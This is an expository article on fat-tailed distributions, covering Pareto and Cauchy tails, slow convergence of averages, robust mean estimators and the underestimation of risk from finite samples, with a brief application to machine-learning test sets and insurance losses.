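# Fat-tailed distributions without a finite variance, and what a finite test set can say about risk

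## What does it mean for a distribution to have no variance?

In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a large value falls only as a power of that value. Financial returns, flood damage and earthquake sizes are common examples. If the power is low enough, extreme values contribute so much that the distribution has no variance, and if it is lower still, the distribution has no mean either. The standard rules for estimating an average from a sample require the mean to exist, and most also require a variance.

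If a machine learning model passes ten thousand tests, that is good evidence that failures are rare among similar cases. But the tests give no information about how bad a failure would be, because no failure occurred. This gap hardly matters if the worst outcome is a mislabelled photograph, but if outcomes range from a scratched bumper to a collision with many deaths, a single event outside the test may matter more than all the tested cases combined.

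### Distributions, averages and samples

A distribution gives the probability that an uncertain quantity X falls in any given range. For a continuous quantity, the density f(x) is a curve whose area over an interval is the probability that X falls there. The survival function S(x) is the probability that X exceeds x. The tail is the part of the distribution far from its centre, and S(x) for large x describes it. There is no agreed point where a tail begins. *Fat-tailed and long-tailed distributions* (2014), a post from the statistics software company SAS, explains that the point cannot be defined as a number of standard deviations, because some distributions do not have a standard deviation.

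The mean is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability, or ∫ x f(x) dx. The variance is the mean of the squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. All three depend on the whole distribution, including values nobody has yet observed. Any finite list of numbers has an average and a variance, but Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011) warn in *Fat-Tailed Distributions* that these sample figures "may not be converging to anything".

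For a learned model, the quantity of interest is the loss, which measures how bad an outcome is. A loss can be bounded (0 for a pass, 1 for a failure) or unbounded (damage, cost, deaths). Developers score the model on a test set, which is a set of cases held back from training. The model's error rate is the share of cases it fails, and its expected loss is the average loss per case over the whole distribution, including unseen outcomes. The usual analysis treats the test cases as independent and identically distributed, meaning that no case influences another and they all come from the same distribution.

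According to the law of large numbers, the average of n such draws approaches the mean as n grows, provided that the mean is finite. If the variance σ² is also finite, the central limit theorem applies, and for large n the error of the average is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√n. Most textbook error bars come from this result, as does the rule that quadrupling the data halves the error.

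Taleb (2020) states in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the law of large numbers does not require a finite variance. When the mean is finite and the variance infinite, the average of n draws has infinite variance for every n, but it still converges to the mean as n grows. Convergence is often very slow, and there is no finite σ/√n to measure the remaining error. Cooke and colleagues correctly describe the variance of the average as infinite, but they are mistaken in writing that the average does not converge to the mean.

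### The Pareto and Cauchy distributions

The Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe wealth, is the simplest one-sided power law. It has a minimum value m and a survival function

S(x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m.

The number α (alpha) is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Doubling x multiplies S(x) by 2^(−α), whatever the value of x. With α = 1.5, about 35 percent of the values that exceed any given level also exceed twice that level. By contrast, Taleb's figures give a Gaussian quantity a probability of 0.00135 of exceeding three standard deviations and about one in a billion of exceeding six, so fewer than one in a million of the values past three also exceed six.

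Cooke and colleagues illustrate the contrast with human height and hurricane costs. Someone who knows nobody taller than 2 metres does not expect the next record to be 4 metres. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 cost 41.5 billion dollars at 2011 prices, and Katrina, the next hurricane to break the American record, cost 91 billion.

Whether the Pareto mean exists comes down to one integral. Set m = 1 for simplicity. The density is minus the slope of the survival function, which gives f(x) = α/x^(α+1). Values up to some cutoff B then contribute to the mean

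α ∫ x^(−α) dx from 1 to B = [α/(α−1)] · (1 − B^(1−α)), if α is not 1.

If α is above 1, the term B^(1−α) shrinks to zero as B grows, and the mean converges to α/(α−1), or αm/(α−1) for a general minimum m. If α is below 1, the term grows without limit. At α = 1, the integral is the logarithm of B, which also grows without limit, but slowly. So the mean is finite only for α above 1.

The variance depends on the mean of x², which puts one more power of x under the integral:

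α ∫ x^(1−α) dx from 1 to B.

By the same reasoning this settles only if α is above 2. The variance is then αm²/[(α−1)²(α−2)]. For α = 1.5 the two integrals come apart visibly as the cutoff moves out:

| Cutoff B | Contribution to the mean | Contribution to the mean of x² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.70 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 2.97 | 297 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.997 | 2,997 |

The mean is close to its final value of 3 by the second row. The mean square grows about tenfold each time the range extends a hundredfold, and it never converges. Some measures of spread are still finite. For example, Taleb notes that the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean without squaring, is finite for α between 1 and 2.

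The Cauchy distribution is a two-sided case. Its standard form has the density

f(x) = 1/[π(1 + x²)],

and a general version replaces x by (x − x₀)/s and divides the density by s, where x₀ is the centre and s the scale. A person who stands one metre from an endless straight wall and kicks a ball towards it, choosing every angle with equal probability, produces exactly this distribution of hits along the wall. Most balls land nearby, but a kick almost parallel to the wall can travel any distance before it strikes. The survival function is 1/2 − arctan(x)/π, which for large x is close to 1/(πx), so the tail exponent is 1.

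Near the centre a Cauchy curve looks much like a Gaussian. The difference shows further out, in the probability of landing beyond a given distance on either side:

| Distance from the centre, in scale units | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 20% |
| 10 | about 1.5 × 10^(−23) | 6.3% |

The Gaussian unit in this table is the standard deviation. The Cauchy has no standard deviation, so its unit is the scale s, the distance from the centre within which half of all values fall. If the Gaussian is also measured by the distance that contains half its values, ten units equal 6.7 standard deviations, and the probability of a value beyond them is still only about 1.5 in a hundred billion. In a simulation in QuantEcon's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, a lecture from an open teaching project in economics, a million Gaussian draws all stayed within five standard deviations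 of the centre. A million Cauchy draws would include about 63,000 beyond ten scale units.

A distribution with "no variance" has either an infinite variance or an undefined one. A Pareto distribution with α above 1 and at most 2 has a mean, but the average squared distance from it diverges, so the variance is infinite. The Cauchy distribution's variance is undefined because there is no mean from which to measure distance.

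The Cauchy distribution has no mean, even though its curve is symmetric about zero. The positive half of the integral ∫ x f(x) dx is plus infinity and the negative half is minus infinity, so their sum has no value. Cutting the integral off at −B and B gives zero for every B, but cutting it off at −B and 2B gives a result that approaches 0.22 as B grows. The definition of a mean gives no reason to prefer either cutoff. The centre of a Cauchy is its median, which exists and can be estimated well from a sample. A Pareto distribution with α at or below 1 has only one tail, so its mean is infinite rather than undefined. Its variance is undefined too, because there is no finite mean to deviate from.

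Comparing exponents across publications requires checking whether they describe the survival function or the density. The density comes from differentiating the survival function, so it falls one power faster. If the survival function is proportional to x^(−α), the density is proportional to x^(−(α+1)). Taleb uses α for the exponent of the survival function, as do Cooke and colleagues, while SAS uses it for the exponent of the density. The Cauchy density falls as 1/x², so its tail exponent is 1, and a reader who took it to be 2 would wrongly conclude that the distribution has a mean.

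### Heavy, fat and long tails

Definitions of "fat-tailed" vary. SAS calls a density thin-tailed if it falls faster than an exponential and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. It uses "fat-tailed" for heavy tails in which extreme sizes matter and the mean or variance may not exist. In the strict sense, a fat tail is one that falls as a power law, and this is the useful definition for deciding which moments (means of powers of X) exist. A distribution with such a tail can still have a finite variance, as it does when α = 4, where the mean is also finite.

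In internet commerce, a "long tail" is a large number of different kinds of thing, each of them rare. A few search terms are extremely common, for example, while many millions are each searched only once or a handful of times. Other writers use the phrase for the sizes of events. AI Safety Book's *Why is it difficult to plan responses to tail events in advance?*, an exercise from an online textbook, describes forest fires as "long-tailed" because one fire can spread and become enormous, and shark attacks as thin-tailed because one shark cannot attack many people at once.

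Taleb avoids the terms "heavy-tailed" and "long-tailed" and instead uses three nested classes. The widest class, thick-tailed, includes any distribution with more extreme values than a Gaussian, as measured by the fourth power of the deviations. The next class is the subexponential distributions, in which a very large sum almost always comes mostly from a single term. If two people chosen at random have a combined wealth of 36 million dollars, one of them most likely has nearly all of it. Power laws are the narrowest class.

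The log-normal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian, falls between these last two classes. It is subexponential and therefore heavy-tailed, but all its moments are finite, so it is not fat-tailed in the strict sense. Its standard deviation can still be many times its mean. When σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 3, the ratio is about ninety. The log-normal can also look like a power law over any range that data are likely to cover. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the density of a power law is a straight line, while that of a log-normal bends downwards. At σ = 3 its slope changes by only about 0.5 over a hundredfold range of sizes, compared with 4.6 at σ = 1, and noisy data can easily hide such a slight bend.

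### A fire insurer's expected loss

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies these ideas to an imaginary fire insurance company and shows how much can depend on one exponent. The company takes in 2.5 million dollars a month. Claims are low in most months, but reach about 5 million roughly once a year and about 25 million roughly once in ten years. In general, for large N, claims of around N million come once every N^1.5 months. The post gives the expected profit in a random month as negative infinity.

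Suppose the rule describes claims of N million or more. Then S(N) = N^(−1.5), the tail exponent is 1.5, and with a minimum of 1 million the mean monthly claim is 1.5/0.5 = 3 million. The company loses half a million dollars a month in expectation, but it would look sound for long stretches because claims stay below revenue in about three months out of four. The post specifies the rule only for large N, so the 3 million figure depends on the assumed minimum, but the expected loss is finite whatever the minimum is.

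The post correctly states that a density proportional to 1/x^k, with k above 1 and at most 2, is a proper distribution with an infinite mean. If the 1.5 in the rule is this k, the tail exponent is only 0.5 and the answer of negative infinity follows. The rule can be read this way if "around" means a band of fixed width, such as half a million dollars either side of N million. But the post's other figures fit this reading badly. With a tail exponent of 0.5 and the same minimum, claims of 25 million or more would arrive every five months, whereas the post describes a claim of that size as a once-in-a-decade event. Its figures match a tail exponent of 1.5, which makes k equal to 2.5 and the mean finite. A rule of N million or more every N months would have given the intended result.

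The slip matters for the post's argument. In the second half of the story, the company investigates each big fire, prevents that sort from happening again, and so eliminates 95 percent of fires. According to the post, the expected profit is still negative infinity, so fixing problems as they come up cannot deal with a long tail. This is true with a tail exponent of 0.5, because the expected cost stays infinite however many of the smaller claims are removed. But with an exponent of 1.5, if the prevented fires are the smallest 95 percent, the remaining ones cost about 1.1 million a month on average, and the company earns a healthy profit.

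Several commenters objected that an insurer's losses have a ceiling. One put it at 10 billion dollars, the cost of every insured building burning down, and concluded that the company was profitable after all. A bounded quantity does have a finite mean and a finite variance, but the mean claim still exceeds revenue under either reading of the rule. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the ceiling lowers the mean only from 3 million to 2.98 million. With an exponent of 0.5, it turns an infinite mean into one of 199 million a month. The author replied that the size of real events is indeed bounded, and that most long-tail problems come from large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences. That claim is about how many kinds of failure there are, and it can be true even when the mean and variance are finite.

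A ceiling on the monthly claim also gives the insurer a finite variance, but its size depends mostly on where the ceiling is. At a tail exponent of 1.5, a limit of 1 billion dollars makes the standard deviation about 11 million, and a limit of 10 billion makes it about 20 million, while the mean hardly changes. The company is unlikely to be able to determine the ceiling from its past claims.

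## Why does more data help so little?

Recording more claims improves the fire insurer's estimate of the average claim slowly, if at all, because the claims have infinite variance. If the variance were finite, a hundred times as many months of data would cut the error by a factor of ten. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the same improvement takes about a thousand times as many months, and with an exponent of 1 or less the average never settles.

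### The average of Cauchy draws

The average of any number of independent draws from a Cauchy distribution has the same distribution as a single draw. A short proof uses the characteristic function of a random quantity X, φ(t) = E[e^(itX)], where E denotes the mean, i is the square root of −1 and t is any real number. This function exists even when X has no mean, because e^(itX) always has size 1. It determines the distribution completely, and for a sum of independent quantities it is the product of their characteristic functions.

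For the standard Cauchy distribution, φ(t) = e^(−|t|). Transforming this back into a density confirms it:

(1/2π) ∫ e^(−itx) e^(−|t|) dt = (1/2π) [1/(1 + ix) + 1/(1 − ix)] = 1/[π(1 + x²)].

Dividing a draw by n replaces t with t/n. The average of n independent draws therefore has the characteristic function

[φ(t/n)]^n = [e^(−|t|/n)]^n = e^(−|t|),

which is also that of a single draw. So the average of n standard Cauchy draws is again standard Cauchy, whatever n is. A single draw lands more than ten scale units from the centre 6.3 percent of the time, and so does the average of a million draws.

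More data helps so little with Cauchy draws because the largest draw grows as fast as the sample. In half of all large samples of size n, the most extreme draw is more than 0.92n scale units from the centre. Dividing by n still leaves more than 0.92 units, so one draw can move the average by about as much as a typical single observation. *Fat tails are weird*, a blog post, shows the effect in simulated running averages of up to a million draws. The Gaussian average settles quickly, the Pareto average with α = 1.5 settles much more slowly, and the Cauchy average keeps jumping.

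### Stable distributions and the rate of convergence

The Cauchy distribution is one of the stable distributions. The sum of independent draws from a stable distribution has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a change of location and scale. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains that only a few stable distributions have an explicit formula for their probabilities. The best known are the Gaussian, the Cauchy and the one-sided Lévy distribution, which has a tail exponent of 1/2.

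The symmetric stable distributions have characteristic functions of the form e^(−|t|^α), with α above 0 and at most 2. The Gaussian is the case α = 2, and for smaller values α is the tail exponent. The calculation for the Cauchy works for all of them:

[φ(t/n)]^n = e^(−n·|t/n|^α) = e^(−|t·n^(−(1−1/α))|^α).

The average of n draws has a distribution with the same shape as that of a single draw, but its width is multiplied by n^(−(1−1/α)). For α = 2, this factor is the familiar 1/√n. For α = 1, it is 1, as in the Cauchy proof. For α = 1/2, it is n, so averaging widens the distribution. For example, the average of 100 Lévy draws has the same distribution as a single draw multiplied by 100.

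Real losses rarely follow a stable distribution exactly, but the generalised central limit theorem extends the result to other power laws. If n independent draws have a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the sum of their deviations from the true mean, divided by n^(1/α), approaches a stable distribution with the same α as n grows. The error of the sample mean therefore shrinks as n^(−(1−1/α)). The size of the largest draw also explains this rate. About one Pareto draw in n exceeds n^(1/α) times the minimum, so the largest of n draws is roughly that big, and it contributes an amount of order n^(1/α)/n to the average, which is about as large as the average's error.

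For α = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3). Halving the error takes eight times the data instead of four, and the cost rises steeply as α approaches 1:

| Tail exponent α | Error of the average shrinks as | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| above 2 | n^(−0.5) | 100 times as much |
| 1.75 | n^(−0.43) | 215 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | n^(−0.2) | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | 100 billion times |

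Capping the insurer's claims restores the 1/√n rate, but only in very long records. Without a cap, a claim of 10 billion dollars or more would arrive about once in a million months. Until the record is roughly that long, a cap of 10 billion dollars hardly affects the average, and the error keeps shrinking more slowly than 1/√n.

These rates also assume independent draws. *Fat tails are weird* shows why this matters with the average of 80,000 random pixel values between 0 and 1, which has a standard deviation of about 0.001. When the post adds the same small random shift, of at most 0.012 in either direction, to every pixel, the average regularly lands more than six of its original standard deviations from the centre. Every variance here is finite, but more pixels would not help, because a shared shift does not average out.

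### Taleb's kappa

A rate of convergence describes very large samples. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure for samples of any size, which he calls kappa (κ). Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of the sum of n draws. Starting from a single draw, κ is the number that satisfies

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ)).

For Gaussian draws, M(n) grows as √n, so κ is 0. If M(n) grows as fast as n, averaging more draws does not reduce the error, and κ is 1. For a stable distribution with α between 1 and 2, κ equals 2 − α at every sample size.

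For other distributions κ changes with n. Taleb calculates 0.63 for a Pareto with α = 1.5 over the first hundred draws, still well above the limit of 0.5. With M(1) = 2.31 million dollars for the insurer's monthly claims, the average error after a hundred months is about 0.67 million. The company is trying to detect a loss of half a million a month, so eight years of records are not enough to tell whether it is solvent. Gaussian claims with the same M(1) would give an average error of 0.23 million.

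A finite variance does not guarantee a low κ. Taleb regards any κ above 0.15 as a sign that Gaussian error bars are unreliable, and a Pareto with α = 4 still has a κ of 0.21 after a hundred draws. For a log-normal with σ = 3, Taleb's approximation for the sum of two draws gives a κ of about 0.97, which is higher than the 0.83 of a Pareto with α = 1.25, whose variance is infinite.

Taleb then converts κ into sample sizes. He scales each distribution to have the same M(1) as a Gaussian and calculates how many draws its average needs to be as accurate as the average of 30 Gaussian draws. His best-known result is for the "80/20" Pareto, named after the rule that 20% of the people hold 80% of the wealth. He sets its tail exponent at about 1.14 and concludes that it needs more than a billion observations.

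That figure is too high by a factor of several hundred. Taleb's conversion formula raises 30 to the power 1/(1−κ), but his definition of κ gives a different exponent. The error of an average is M(n)/n, which shrinks as n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)). It matches the Gaussian error for 30 observations, 30^(−1/2), when n = 30^((2−κ)/(2(1−κ))). The table compares his published figures with recalculated ones. Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom is a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution with tail exponent 3.

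| Distribution | Taleb's published figure | Recalculated from his definition |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 120 | about 45 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 543 | about 60 |
| Pareto, α = 1.14 | more than 1,000,000,000 | about 1,600,000 |

The mean absolute error of an average is at most σ/√n. For this Student's t, that bound alone shows that 75 draws are enough, which independently supports the lower numbers.

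The corrected "80/20" figure still means over 50,000 times as much data as in the Gaussian case, but it depends heavily on the assumed exponent. An exponent of 1.16 reproduces the 80/20 split exactly and lowers the requirement to about 350,000 observations. The calculation also assumes independent draws from a known distribution with a finite mean. With only a sample, one would first have to estimate α, and a small error in that estimate would change the answer by a factor of several.

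### Pooling losses with an infinite mean

If α is 1 or less, the sample average of one-sided losses grows without limit as data accumulate. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of α in this range, including 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyber incidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. They accept that the world's money is finite, but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better. They also point out that quantities with infinite means can arise from ordinary ones. If U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, then 1/U exceeds x with probability 1/x, so it has a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

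Insurers pool independent losses because the average is normally less risky than any one of them. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that pooling increases the risk for independent Pareto losses with α at or below 1. The average of several such losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance.

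For two losses with α = 1 and a minimum of 1, the proof is short. Choose a level x above 1. If either loss reaches 2x − 1, the average reaches x, because the other loss is at least 1. Each loss reaches 2x − 1 with probability p = 1/(2x − 1), so at least one does with probability

1 − (1 − p)² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

This is larger than 1/x, the probability that a single loss exceeds x, because x(4x − 3) exceeds (2x − 1)² by x − 1. The exact difference is modest. The probability of exceeding 10 is 10 percent for a single loss and 11.5 percent for the average of two.

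The effect is stronger below α = 1. Because a single loss usually dominates a very large sum, the probability that the average of n losses exceeds a high level x is close to n·S(nx), which equals n^(1−α)·S(x). Averaging ten losses therefore roughly doubles the chance of exceeding a very high level when α = 0.7, but cuts it to about a third when α = 1.5. Pooling gives each member a smaller share of each loss but exposes them to more losses, and when the mean is infinite, the greater exposure outweighs the smaller shares.

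When losses have a finite mean, their average cannot exceed every level at least as often as a single loss does, and some levels more often, because its mean would then be higher than that of a single loss, and the two means are equal. Chen and colleagues show that the average can exceed every level exactly as often as a single loss only if all the losses are identical in every outcome. A ceiling on losses makes their mean finite, so pooling can no longer increase the risk at every level. However, a ceiling of B does not change whether the average of n losses exceeds a level below B/n, so pooling still increases the risk of exceeding those levels.

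An insurer that must hold enough capital to cover all but the worst 1 percent of outcomes therefore needs more capital per loss after pooling. It is less clear what a risk-averse insurer should prefer under standard expected-utility theory because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, expected utility is minus infinity with or without pooling. If the Pareto quantities are gains, such as profits from research, the same inequality means that spreading the investment is better. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) compares portfolios with different degrees of diversification and concludes that the choice depends on whether the quantities are gains or losses, not on the investor's attitude to risk.

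Later work has widened the class of distributions. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, allows the losses to have different distributions and compares the pool with a single loss picked at random. He also covers Pareto losses that take only whole-number values. For these, an equally weighted average is riskier than one loss at every level, although some unequal weightings are not.

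An average over test cases is a pool of this kind. If the losses had an infinite mean, larger test sets would tend to give higher averages, and no sample size would make the average a stable estimate.

### Medians and robust means

Robust statistics, the study of estimators that extreme values cannot easily upset, offers a reply: use something other than the sample average. For the Cauchy distribution the median works very well. The share of n draws that fall below the true centre has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Near the centre, the density 1/π converts a share into a distance, so the sample median has a standard error of about

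[1/(2√n)]/(1/π) = π/(2√n) ≈ 1.57/√n.

A million draws are enough to locate the centre to within about 0.0016 scale units, but their average is no better an estimate than a single draw. The centre can still be estimated when the tails are even fatter, provided the distribution is symmetric. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) considers symmetric draws whose size exceeds y with probability at most y^(−α), for any positive α. The median of m draws then lies within 4^(1/α) of the centre with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−m/8). With α = 0.5 and 80 draws, the median is within 16 units of the centre in all but at most about one sample in 11,000.

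Losses are seldom symmetric, so their median and mean differ. To estimate the mean itself, statisticians developed the median-of-means estimator, which Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, describe along with its main rivals. It works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable probability of failure, δ.
2. Divide the n draws into k blocks of equal size, where k is 8·log(1/δ), rounded up.
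3. Calculate the average of each block.
4. Take the median of these k averages.

Suppose each block contains m draws and the variance σ² is finite. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average lies within 2σ/√m of the mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half the block averages are, which has probability at most e^(−k/8), and this is no more than δ. The median's error is therefore at most σ√(32·log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. One huge draw affects only one block's average, and the median does not depend on how far off that average is.

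The mathematician Olivier Catoni proposed a different estimator. The ordinary average is the value y at which the deviations X − y sum to zero. Catoni replaces each deviation with ψ(c(X − y)), where c is a tuning constant and, in one version, ψ(u) = log(1 + u + u²/2) for positive u, with the mirror image for negative u. For small deviations ψ(u) is close to u, but a scaled deviation of 100 counts as only 8.5. Lugosi and Mendelson show that the resulting bound has the best possible constant. However, choosing c requires knowing the variance, or at least an upper bound for it.

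With 10,000 draws, the guarantees for the two estimators and the plain average are as follows:

| Chance of a larger error | Plain average, any finite variance | Median-of-means | Catoni | Plain average, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.10σ | 0.12σ | 0.033σ | 0.026σ |
| 1 in a million | 10σ | 0.21σ | 0.054σ | 0.049σ |

Median-of-means has a better guarantee than the plain average only at high confidence. If the allowed chance of failure is 1 percent, its error bound is slightly larger than the plain average's, but at one in a million it is nearly fifty times smaller. The user must choose the confidence level before computing either robust estimator. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that, if a finite variance is the only assumption, no single estimator can achieve bounds of this quality at all confidence levels.

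### The slower rate under infinite variance

When the variance is infinite, median-of-means still works, provided that some lower moment exists. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, study this case for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. They assume that the mean of |X − μ|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, where μ is the mean of X. The error then shrinks as

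(log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

When ε = 1, the guaranteed error shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). For a Pareto with α = 1.5, ε can be anything below 0.5, so the guaranteed rate can be arbitrarily close to n^(−1/3), the rate of the plain average. Bubeck and colleagues confirm that the plain average has the same dependence on n and that the robust estimators improve only the dependence on δ. Catoni's estimator gives no comparable guarantee here because it relies on the variance. With α = 1.5, cutting the error tenfold still takes about a thousand times as much data.

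No estimator can improve on this rate without further assumptions, a result that Lugosi and Mendelson credit to Bubeck and colleagues and to Devroye, Lerasle, Lugosi and Oliveira. A two-valued loss, similar to one that Bubeck and colleagues use, shows why. Suppose the loss is 100 with probability one in a thousand and otherwise zero, so that its mean is 0.1. With probability 37 percent, a sample of a thousand draws contains only zeros, exactly like a sample from a process that never causes a loss. Given such a sample, any estimator must return the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong by at least 0.05 for one of them.

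Now take a million draws, with a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 10,000 on each. The chance of seeing no loss is again 37 percent, and the mean loss is 0.01. Both examples satisfy the same tail condition, because the mean of X^1.5 is exactly 1 in each. A thousand times as much data has reduced the unavoidable error only tenfold. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) still relies on median-of-means and obtains the same exponent for how error shrinks with sample size. To converge faster, an estimator would need to assume something about the tail's shape beyond the existence of a moment.

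### The centre and the expected loss

Robust estimators suit problems in which the extreme values are noise. If a sensor measuring a fixed length occasionally returns an absurd reading, the median of the readings is still a good estimate of the length. But in a loss record, the extreme values are part of what is being estimated.

The fire insurer's median monthly claim is 1.59 million dollars, and a long record would give an accurate estimate of it. Revenue is 2.5 million a month, so a manager who relied on the median would expect a monthly profit of 0.9 million, but the company loses half a million a month on average. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, is only somewhat better. The largest 1 percent of claims make up about 22 percent of the expected total. Removing them, along with the smallest 1 percent, gives an average of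 2.4 million, so the company still appears profitable.

Median-of-means and the more careful forms of trimming avoid this permanent bias. Lugosi and Mendelson describe a trimmed mean that discards a shrinking share of the data as the sample grows, so it approaches the true mean when the variance is finite. With a fixed amount of data, though, these methods also reduce the influence of the largest losses, and their estimates tend to be too low when losses are one-sided.

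The guarantees also require the user to know σ when the variance is finite, or a bound on the mean of |X − μ|^(1+ε) when it is infinite. The insurer could estimate that mean from past claims, but raising the deviations to a power above 1 makes their tail fatter. With ε = 0.4, the tail exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.07, and halving the estimate's error would take about 33,000 times as much data.

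## Why does a sample of losses usually look too safe?

If losses have a finite mean, the sample average's overestimates and underestimates cancel across many samples of the same size. But when losses are one-sided and fat-tailed, most samples contain no very large loss, so their averages fall a little below the true mean. The few samples that do contain one overestimate the mean by a wide margin.

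The fire insurer's claims average 3 million dollars a month, against revenue of 2.5 million. With a tail exponent of 1.5 and a minimum claim of 1 million, half of all ten-year records contain no claim above 31 million. The average claim is 2.48 million across those records, so the company appears to make a small profit, and 3.52 million across the rest. Averaging over all the records gives the correct 3 million, but the company has only one record to estimate from.

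### How often the average falls short

For a one-sided tail with α between 1 and 2, the share of samples that underestimate the mean approaches 1/α as the samples grow. By the generalised central limit theorem, the error of the sample average, suitably scaled, approaches a stable distribution with its entire fat tail on one side, and a draw from that distribution falls below its mean with probability 1/α. The average is therefore too low in about two in three large samples at α = 1.5, and in about ten in eleven at α = 1.1. More data reduce the error but do not bring this share down to one half, which is its limit when the variance is finite.

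Sample averages of losses usually err low rather than high because losses are one-sided. If α is at or below 1, the mean loss is infinite, so every sample average is below it. Averages of symmetric Cauchy draws fall above the centre as often as below it, and the Cauchy distribution has no mean.

Single losses are more lopsided than averages. Taleb remarks that 92 percent of the observations from an "80/20" power law lie below the true mean. A Pareto loss exceeds its own mean, αm/(α−1), with probability

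((α−1)/α)^α.

For α = 1.15, the probability that a loss exceeds the mean is 0.096, so 90.4 percent of losses are below the mean. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) use the same exponent for profits with rare large losses and report that over 90 percent of results are better than the mean. A share of 92 percent requires an α of about 1.12, while the exponent that gives the 80/20 split, 1.16, yields 89.9 percent. The remark is therefore right to within a couple of percentage points. At the insurer's α = 1.5, the share is still 81 percent.

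The effect also occurs when the variance is finite. For log-normal losses, Taleb and Sandis calculate that 69 percent are smaller than the mean when σ is 1, and 84 percent when σ is 2. At σ = 3 the same formula gives 93 percent.

Taleb and Sandis are mainly concerned with people who profit when a sample of losses looks too safe. In their model, a manager receives a share of each period's gains, pays nothing back after a loss, and loses the job when a large loss comes. If a good year has probability F, the manager expects F/(1−F) good years before the first bad one. Suppose one strategy earns 1 million dollars in nine years out of ten and loses 9 million in the tenth, so it averages zero. Another earns 1 million in 99 years out of 100 and loses 199 million in the other, so it loses 1 million a year on average. The manager expects nine paid years from the first strategy and 99 from the second.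 Anyone who selects managers by their track records will therefore tend to choose strategies whose large losses have not happened yet.

### The share of the mean beyond the largest loss

How much of the mean a typical sample misses depends on the tail exponent. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, values up to a level K contribute [α/(α−1)] · (1 − K^(1−α)) to the total mean of α/(α−1), so the share that comes from values above K is K^(1−α). The largest of n draws is typically near n^(1/α), and setting K to this value gives a hidden share of

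n^(−(1−1/α)),

which shrinks at the same rate as the error of the sample average.

| Tail exponent α | Typical largest of 1,000 losses | Share of the mean beyond it | Typical largest of 1,000,000 losses | Share of the mean beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 52 | 5% | 2,700 | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 10% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1.25 | 251 | 25% | 63,000 | 6% |
| 1.1 | 534 | 53% | 285,000 | 28% |

At α = 1.1, more than half of the expected loss comes from events larger than any in a typical sample of a thousand. Reducing that share to 10 percent would require a sample of 100 billion.

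The largest draw varies from sample to sample, so Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, averages over its possible values. If the smallest possible value is 1, the expected hidden part of the mean is n^(1/α−1) · Γ(1−1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With a thousand draws, this is 9 percent of the mean at α = 1.5 and 51 percent at α = 1.1, close to the simpler estimates in the table.

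He also notes that after n draws, the probability of exceeding the sample maximum averages about 1/n whatever the tail. After a thousand draws from a Gaussian or a Pareto distribution, roughly one case in a thousand will be more extreme than anything seen so far. For a Gaussian quantity, the values beyond a typical maximum contribute only 0.3 percent of a standard deviation to the mean. Under a fat tail, they account for far more of the expected loss.

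Taleb goes too far in adding that, for losses of this kind, "the sample mean will necessarily be underestimating the true mean". If we draw one more loss after the first n, each of the n + 1 losses is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/(n+1). The hidden part of the mean is what such records contribute to the expected value of the new loss. It equals the average size of the largest of n + 1 losses, divided by n + 1. The largest loss contributes the same amount, on average, to a sample average of n + 1 losses. So the largest observed loss compensates, on average, for the hidden part of the mean.

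The largest loss in a sample is usually smaller than its average across samples, because a few samples contain enormous losses that raise the average. At α = 1.1, only about 7 percent of large samples have a largest loss as big as that average, and at α = 1.5 about 20 percent do. The sample mean is also usually too low, even though it is unbiased.

### The empirical distribution

The empirical distribution of a sample gives each of the n observed values a probability of 1/n and every other value a probability of zero. Taleb objects that "the empirical distribution is not empirical". His example is an engineer who plans levees from past floods. The empirical distribution gives any flood higher than the worst on record a probability of zero. Before that worst flood happened, the same method would have given it a probability of zero too, because it was higher than every earlier flood.

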